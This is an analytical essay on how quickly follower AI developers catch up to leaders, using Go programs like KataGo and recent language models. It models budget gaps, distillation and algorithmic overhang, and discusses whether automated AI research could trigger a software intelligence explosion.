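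### How long a follower with less money waits

A follower that already has the method may still have a smaller budget than the leader. A simple model shows how long that delays it.

Suppose a leader spends a budget B on training and reaches some capability today. The cost of reaching the same capability then falls by a factor g every year, as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so after t years it is B / gᵗ. A follower with a budget of B / k can afford it when

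B / gᵗ = B / k,

which means that gᵗ = k, and so

t = ln(k) / ln(g).

Several Chinese companies are followers with roughly a tenth of the leader's budget, or less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

For g, there are figures in Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these make g about 3.6, and

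t = ln(10) / ln(3.6) = 2.30 / 1.28 ≈ 1.8 years,

or about 22 months.

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the budget gap, a leader's head start grows much more slowly than its budget. A follower with a hundredth of the budget waits 3.6 years and one with a thousandth waits 5.4, since each further tenfold gap adds the same 22 months. The rate of progress, g, matters just as much. If g were 10, a follower with a tenth of the budget would wait one year, and if it were 2, more than three.

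Two price comparisons in the same paper give similar values of g. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. All these figures are old, and most concern image recognition.

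The figures for Go are similar. KataGo's June 2019 run, 20 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, used perhaps a fourteenth of the network evaluations in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. If the two programs were equally strong, which nobody can check, g would be about 4.9 a year from algorithms alone. But the computation needed didn't fall smoothly. Much of the drop came when Wu combined a set of techniques in one program, so a follower who waited might have gained nothing for a long time and then a factor of ten at once.

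The formula also leaves out the time a follower needs to learn and apply the improvements. Even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need to run its own training, for which Epoch AI allows about three months, and the leader would keep working during that time.

### The leader gains from the same efficiency

A follower can reach the leader's old level without narrowing the gap. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs: more groups can afford a given capability (the access effect), and any given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). The leader benefits from the performance effect as much as anyone.

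In the waiting-time model, access keeps spreading but the lead stays the same length. If the leader keeps spending B, then after t years its money buys as much as B × gᵗ would have bought at the start, and the follower's buys as much as B × gᵗ / k would have. With a tenfold gap (k = 10) and g = 3.6, the follower is always where the leader was 22 months before, whether they started last year or ten years ago.

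This is why DeepMind's decision to retire matters so much to the lesson from Go. Wu published his techniques, so DeepMind could have used them too if it had still been training Go programs in 2019. The efficiency gains that let KataGo run on 28 GPUs (the access effect) would have produced a much stronger program on DeepMind's hardware (the performance effect).

Budgets in the wider AI industry have also been growing. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest models doubled every six months after 2010, or grew fourfold a year. Combined with their rate for algorithms, that makes a tenfold gain each year (4 × 2.5). If a follower's budget grows just as fast and stays at a tenth of the leader's, its lag is one year instead of 22 months, because the leader's budget was much smaller a year ago. If the follower can't raise the money, k and the lag both grow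 every year.

In the model so far, everyone learns about improvements at the same time, which Pilz and colleagues doubt. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect advances at the leading companies to spread mostly when employees change jobs, information leaks or someone else has the same idea. Some leaders also design their own chips, as Google did with the TPU, and probably pay less for computation than outsiders.

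A leader can lose its advantage if its product becomes so good that further improvement no longer matters. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best is worth little more than the tenth best. Something similar is true of Go for people who use programs to study, because a professional can learn from any program that is clearly superhuman. In tournaments between programs, however, a program still has to be stronger than its rivals to win. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such contests even with a small advantage, and they give share trading as an example outside games.

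### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one project pulling ahead

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) appeared the day after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, works at the institute on the dangers of advanced AI. He had argued for years with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected useful AI to need many parts and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which many companies would develop and sell to one another.

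Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against that picture. One laboratory had built the best Go player in the world from a single network and a search, without using centuries of human knowledge of the game. He wrote that if nobody else could build the same thing, the reason was Google's special chips, expertise that only DeepMind had, or both. He also found it striking that in two years computer Go had gone from never beating a professional to a level at which DeepMind was "not really bothering any more".

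Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more in a long line of simple, general tools. He said computers already had superhuman ways of sorting lists and fitting lines to data, yet most real problems still took complicated combinations of such tools. He cared about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the whole economy. In an earlier response to Yudkowsky about Go, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he had accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a big advance, but said big advances are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

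Facebook and the volunteers replicated DeepMind's work without TPUs. DeepMind's expertise was a barrier while the company kept it to itself, but stopped being one within months of publication. Yudkowsky was right that one laboratory could get far ahead in Go with a simple method, but the simplicity he stressed also made the method easy to copy. Outsiders would have taken much longer to rebuild the kind of system Hanson expected, made of thousands of specialised parts.

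This evidence doesn't bear on Hanson's main point, because Go is a single narrow task. It also doesn't show that a short lead is harmless, because a Go program that is six months ahead can't use its strength at Go to design a better Go program. Yudkowsky's larger argument was about AI that improves itself, where a lead of a few months might be enough to prevent others from catching up.

### Language models: the same lag without a paper

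The companies that lead in language models differ from the DeepMind of 2017 in most of the ways that made its Go programs easy to match. They publish little about their methods, keep training, and earn billions from being ahead. Their followers have still caught up about as quickly as AlphaGo's did.

The clearest case is the reasoning model, a language model that learns to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method to itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

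*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared leading closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained networks anyone can download. On its set of tests, the open model R1 started 12 points behind the closed o1, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview came out. Two later leads were shorter, with Kimi K2.6 passing Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The paper concludes that the catching-up time halves with each generation of models, but so few cases are weak evidence for that pattern, and six months is more than half of 8.5.

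These counts, like those for AlphaGo Zero, start at release. GPT-4 was finished 218 days before OpenAI released it, so counting from the end of training would add seven months to its lead. Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their own work.

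Epoch AI measures the gap more broadly by combining many benchmarks into one score. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months. A similar study from October 2025 found a gap of three months. The gap is often wider for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months for breaking into computer systems and about seven for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills.

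A lag in months can be misleading when the leader's speed changes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that the usual figure measures the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking figure would measure how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag was about five months by the usual measure. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4. At 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured for the leading models since September 2024, Kimi's developer would need nearly seven months to reach that score.

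If the leader then doubles its speed, the backward lag for the same 8 points halves, although the follower is no closer. So if the lag stays at four months while progress speeds up, the difference in ability is growing. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes these models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

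### Learning from a rival's outputs

With a tenfold gap in budgets, the waiting-time model gives a lag of about a year even when both sides' spending grows quickly. The measured lags are shorter, and one reason is distillation, in which the follower asks the leader's stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Go programmers did something similar. Leela Zero trained on games by Facebook's network, and Jang trained AutoGo against KataGo. Nobody could do this with AlphaGo because outsiders never got to use it. AlphaGo's followers had its method but hardly any of its outputs, whereas the leaders in language models hide their methods and sell their outputs to anyone.

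*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used these to further train one of Alibaba's models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it many times.

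Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The best evidence suggests that distillation helps a lot but not enough to cancel a tenfold gap. Epoch AI looked at models trained on R1's outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on hard science questions, compared with R1's 97% and 72%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Narrow skills transfer more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs severalfold. It adds that a company still has to run large-scale training by trial and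 error to get good reasoning across many tasks.

If distillation turned a tenfold gap into a threefold one, the version of the model with growing budgets would give

t = ln(3) / ln(10) ≈ 0.48 years,

or a little under six months. That is close to the measured lags, but the inputs are too rough for the agreement to prove much. Copied ideas probably shorten the wait too. Epoch AI points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

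Distillation alone can bring a follower up to the leader but not past it. Leela Zero overtook the network it had borrowed from only after much more self-play.

### A leader that speeds up and keeps quiet

The strongest reason to expect longer leads is that language models, unlike Go programs, can help with AI research. METR, an outside evaluator, examined how much they do so at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and studied internal data.

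METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. It also found no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

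In the waiting-time model, this speed-up gives the leader a higher g than its followers. If Anthropic makes 1.9 years' worth of progress in a year and a rival stays at the old pace, the rival falls the equivalent of eleven months further behind every year. Rivals also use AI in their research, so the real difference is smaller. METR's estimate drops to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. That could mean Anthropic is pulling ahead, but METR also suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune theirs more closely to benchmarks.

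Outsiders can't settle this from the report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". DeepMind had published most of its method, but Anthropic evidently believes that even an evaluator's account of how its research is going would help competitors.

It still sells access to its models, though, and rivals can keep learning from the models' answers despite terms that restrict this. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could stop this too, by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to selected customers, but they would lose some of the income that funds the next model.

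## What the efficiency gains say about algorithmic overhang

KataGo overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 V100-years of training. Slower chips can do the same arithmetic given more time, so hardware that could train a superhuman Go program may have existed for years before anyone knew how to train one.

That would be an algorithmic overhang, meaning capability that existing hardware could already deliver if people had better algorithms. A hardware overhang begins later, when the algorithm exists but most of the hardware that could run it is still used for other things. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which people can switch large amounts of hardware to powerful AI systems as soon as the software is ready, and so quickly go from running one such system to running many. Go had a small hardware overhang in May 2018, when Facebook released its network and gaming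 PCs around the world could already run it.

Writers don't use these terms consistently. A commenter on the LessWrong post *prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* pointed out that another writer calls the same situation a hardware overhang, and suggested "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang" as a clearer name. *Taboo "compute overhang"* distinguishes two ways today's hardware could already be enough for human-level AI. Current algorithms might be enough if somebody scaled them up, or important insights might still be missing, which is the only case that would be an algorithmic overhang.

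### Superhuman Go on the GPUs of 2012

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on two gaming GPUs, won an image recognition contest and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Could the GPUs of that year have trained KataGo?

The 1.4 V100-years come to about 12,300 hours. A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion operations a second in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Programs never reach the peak, so suppose that KataGo averaged 30% of it:

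12,300 × 3,600 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.30 ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ operations.

Counting evaluations gives a similar total. One evaluation by a 20x256 network takes about 17 billion operations, and KataGo's run did the equivalent of roughly 90 billion such evaluations, or 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. A figure in Wu's paper suggests a lower total. In about the first two days, 16 self-play GPUs did the equivalent of 2.5 billion evaluations, or 900 a second each. If every GPU had kept that pace, the whole run would have taken 0.6 × 10²¹ operations. That estimate is probably too low, because the early networks were small and GPUs handle small networks less efficiently.

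The Tesla K20X, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in November 2012, could do 3.95 trillion operations a second in single precision (32 bits). At 30% of that, it would have needed

1.7 × 10²¹ / 1.2 trillion ≈ 1.4 billion seconds ≈ 44 years.

A hundred K20Xs would have finished in a little over five months. The GTX 680, a gaming card that sold for $500 in 2012, was about four fifths as fast, so a hundred of them would have taken just under seven months. A well-funded university group could have afforded this four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

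The answer depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Change | K20X-years | Time on 100 K20Xs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44 | 5 months |
| K20X reaches 50% of its peak | 27 | 3 months |
| K20X reaches 10% of its peak | 133 | 16 months |
| lower count of operations | 16 | 2 months |
| training stops once the program passes human level | 8.5 | 1 month |
| KataGo without its Go-specific techniques | 114 | 14 months |
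| AlphaGo Zero's three-day run instead of KataGo's | 620 | 6 years |

Much of the V100's advantage over the K20X comes from half precision, in which it calculates about eight times as fast as in single precision. The K20X had no fast half-precision mode. KataGo's run almost certainly used half precision, because 90 billion evaluations in the time available works out at 40 trillion operations a second on each self-play GPU, far above the V100's single-precision peak of about 16 trillion. The higher total is therefore the right one. If the run had used single precision, a K20X would have been only four times slower than a V100, and the total would fall to about six K20X-years.

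Memory would have been a smaller problem. KataGo's largest network takes up less than 100 megabytes in single precision, and a K20X had six gigabytes. Training needs more memory because it keeps the intermediate results for every position in a training step. Wu used 256 positions per step, the most that fit on one of his GPUs. A K20X might have held a third as many, so a lab would have had to split each step among several chips. This would have affected only a small part of the system, since only one or two of KataGo's GPUs did training.

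The K20X could also read its memory at more than a quarter of the V100's speed, though it did calculations at only about a thirtieth of the V100's speed. It would have spent less of its time waiting for data, so good code could plausibly have reached more than 30% of its peak. But programmers in 2012 had no ready-made library of fast routines for such networks, and a lab that wrote its own might have reached only 10%.

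The finished program would also have been fast enough for tournament games. A search of 1,600 playouts takes about 27 trillion operations, or 23 seconds on one K20X.

Even DeepMind's original method was within reach of 2012 hardware. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 18,688 K20Xs at the end of that year. By this arithmetic it could have repeated AlphaGo Zero's three-day run in about 12 days, though games on such slow chips would have fallen far behind the latest network. So the overhang existed before Wu made training more efficient. His work reduced the hardware required from one of the world's largest computers to a system a university group could buy.

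### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody in 2012 knew how to write KataGo, and much of the missing knowledge was not specific to Go. KataGo's network relies on residual connections, which let information skip layers, and on batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a steady range. Image-recognition researchers published both techniques in 2015. Hernandez and Brown report that batch normalisation cut the computation needed to train one image network by a factor of 14, and that their own few attempts to train a modern network without it failed. A Go programmer in 2012 would have had to invent both techniques or wait for others to do so.

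This affects how fast anyone could have used an overhang, but it isn't evidence against one, because an overhang by definition consists of things nobody has worked out yet. Wu knew that self-play worked and could concentrate on making it more efficient, whereas a researcher in 2012 would have been looking for a method without knowing whether one existed.

Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest savings usually come before a capability first appears, when nobody can measure them. They imagine scaling up DQN, DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo. They think this could easily have taken a thousand or more times as much computation as AlphaGo did. If so, the fiftyfold saving after AlphaGo Zero was smaller than the saving algorithms had already made.

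The 1.4 V100-years also exclude the experiments. Adding KataGo's first serious run and the ablation runs brings the total to about 3.2 V100-years, or 100 K20X-years. Wu also learned from other people's runs. By rough counts of evaluations, AlphaGo Zero's two runs, AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo's final network together used more than 260 times as much computation as KataGo. If all of that computation had been necessary to develop the method, the work would have taken the whole of Titan more than seven months.

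It probably wasn't all necessary, since DeepMind and Facebook were not trying to save computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a more typical ratio, an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computation for final training runs and 90% for experiments. At that ratio, KataGo would have taken 440 K20X-years in all. A thousand K20Xs could have done this in a little over five months, so the hardware still existed, but only a large company or a government laboratory could have paid for it.

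A comparison from chess has the same gap. According to the LessWrong post *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays as well on a 1994 home computer with a 100-megahertz processor as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The post puts the gain from better algorithms at a factor of about 100 in computation, or ten years. But that estimate counts only the computation needed to play. Stockfish's developers tuned the program by running a huge number of test games on modern computers, which a programmer in 1994 could not have done.

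Part of KataGo's saving is specific to Go, but that hardly changes the date, since even without the Go-specific techniques the run would have taken a hundred K20Xs 14 months. More importantly, Go programs generate their own training data, so anyone who had the algorithm needed only computation. In many other fields, a better algorithm and plenty of GPUs would not be enough.

A fixed target also makes progress look large, because a developer who wants the strongest program has to keep using more compute, as KataGo's later runs did. The measured gain also depends on where the target is set. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a 30-fold saving in compute by 2019 instead of 44-fold. KataGo's fiftyfold figure has the same weakness, since Facebook might have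 reached nearly the same strength with a shorter run.

### Savings that only appear at scale

Large savings in compute from better algorithms are common outside Go. LessWrong's page on *computing overhang* cites a 2010 report by advisers to the US president, according to which computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in compute over three years, when the transformer replaced an older type of network.

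In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether all such savings would have been available on old, slow hardware for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, and found that most of the inventions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together improved it by a factor of 7.9. The total stayed below 100 when they included published estimates for changes they could not test.

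The rest of the savings seem to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, which many earlier language models used. The LSTM needed about eight times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's error falls faster as computation increases, so its advantage keeps growing. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to train on more data instead of putting most of their extra computation into larger networks, which reduced the computation needed at that scale by another factor of 3.7.

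On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. The figure for 2023 is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also did not test better training data, which may explain part of the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

They found that the changes together saved a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying the individual savings predicted 21.7. If KataGo's six techniques overlapped as much, together they would have saved a factor of about 4.4, not the 9.1 that Wu got by multiplying. The fiftyfold total would not change, since Wu measured it directly, but the six techniques would explain even less of it.

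If these findings are right, language models had a much smaller overhang on the hardware of 2012 than Go did. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware. A lab that somehow got hold of the transformer's design in 2012 would have gained far less from it than the large companies did in 2023. KataGo's savings, by contrast, appeared in a run with a fiftieth of Facebook's computation. (Some of its techniques did help more on the second day of training than on the first, so Go may have a milder version of the same effect.)

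Today's overhang could be large even if the overhang on old chips was small. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if savings depend on scale, better algorithms can bring a much larger improvement at a large fixed budget than at a small one. The leading companies' data centres could then have more unused capability than any earlier hardware did.

Estimates of current progress vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list two studies in which the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls threefold and 3.5-fold a year, and a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Over seven years, a threefold annual fall compounds to a factor of about 2,200, and a tenfold fall to ten million. Their narrowest measure is the time needed to match the accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text. That time fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

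The studies may disagree partly because they measure progress against different baselines. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with the same improved transformer, which is twice as efficient as an ordinary one at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would seem to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them increases with scale, but would not grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. A rapid historical trend is therefore weak evidence that large savings remain to be found.

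### Could automated research release an overhang quickly?

If there is a large overhang today, a burst of research could turn it into a sudden jump in capability. Eth and Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI systems able to do all AI research might cause such a burst. Better algorithms would make AI more capable on the same chips, the improved AI would find still better algorithms, and progress could accelerate without new hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

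Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a model. Its inputs include the initial speed-up from automation, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and the productivity lost when many copies of an AI work in parallel. They also include the size of the algorithmic overhang, which is the distance between today's software and the best software possible.

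Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating while the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. In simplified form, it is

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources companies put into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and estimate that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. With a return of 1, keeping up the same pace after gaining a point takes 15% more research effort. So the acceleration sustains itself only if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

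For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. To meet the condition, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold (1.15¹⁶ ≈ 9.4). Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the effect of each point to grow, so the condition might hold soon. METR's later finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is a sign that the feedback is getting stronger. It doesn't show that progress would go on accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

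The main argument against an explosion is that experiments need computation. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, so if AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, they will have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips was inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea that helps only at scale looks unimpressive in a small test, so a lab short of chips might discard an idea as important as the transformer.

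Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. If two steps each take half of the computation and AI cuts the computation for one of them by a factor of 100, the total only falls to 50.5% of what it was. KataGo used roughly one GPU in 27 for training and most of the others to play games, so a method that eliminated the training computation would have saved about 4% of the total.

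### What Wu's experiments add

KataGo shows that, at least in Go, researchers could find large efficiency gains without experimenting at the scale of the systems they wanted to improve on. The June run, the earlier run and the ablations took about 1,160 GPU-days in all, 4% of what Facebook used to train ELF OpenGo's final network. Each ablation lasted only two days, but the techniques it tested kept working in a run almost ten times as long.

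Many efficiency gains in language models depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large compute budgets because their budgets were growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that work with less compute. Wu had fewer than 30 GPUs and a strong reason to look for such methods. He found several that DeepMind, with thousands of TPUs, had not used. If language models are similar, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find efficiency gains that the companies have not yet needed to look for.

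But computation limited Wu too. He writes that he lacked the resources for longer ablation runs or an exact comparison with Facebook's or DeepMind's system. An AI that could think instantly would still have had to wait about six weeks for the same 1,160 GPU-days of runs to finish on 28 GPUs. Wu had been testing some of these ideas since at least December 2017, 18 months before the June run ended, so instant thinking could have made the work about 13 times faster. The speedup would be smaller if the AI also had to repeat Wu's earlier tests, which aren't counted here, and larger if it could skip some of the runs. Current systems might also choose worse experiments than Wu did, judging by what Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast about his coding agents.

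Go provides no evidence about how strongly more capable AI speeds up research, which Cunningham and colleagues consider the hardest part of their condition to measure. A stronger Go program doesn't help anyone write the next one, so KataGo's progress always depended on people.

The savings in Go also shrank quickly, from a factor of 50 in Wu's 2019 run to at most 2 in KataGo's next major run. Facebook had copied DeepMind's settings, which left a lot of room for improvement. The leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on training and already employ many people to make it cheaper, so an automated researcher is less likely to find a fiftyfold saving of the same kind at those companies.
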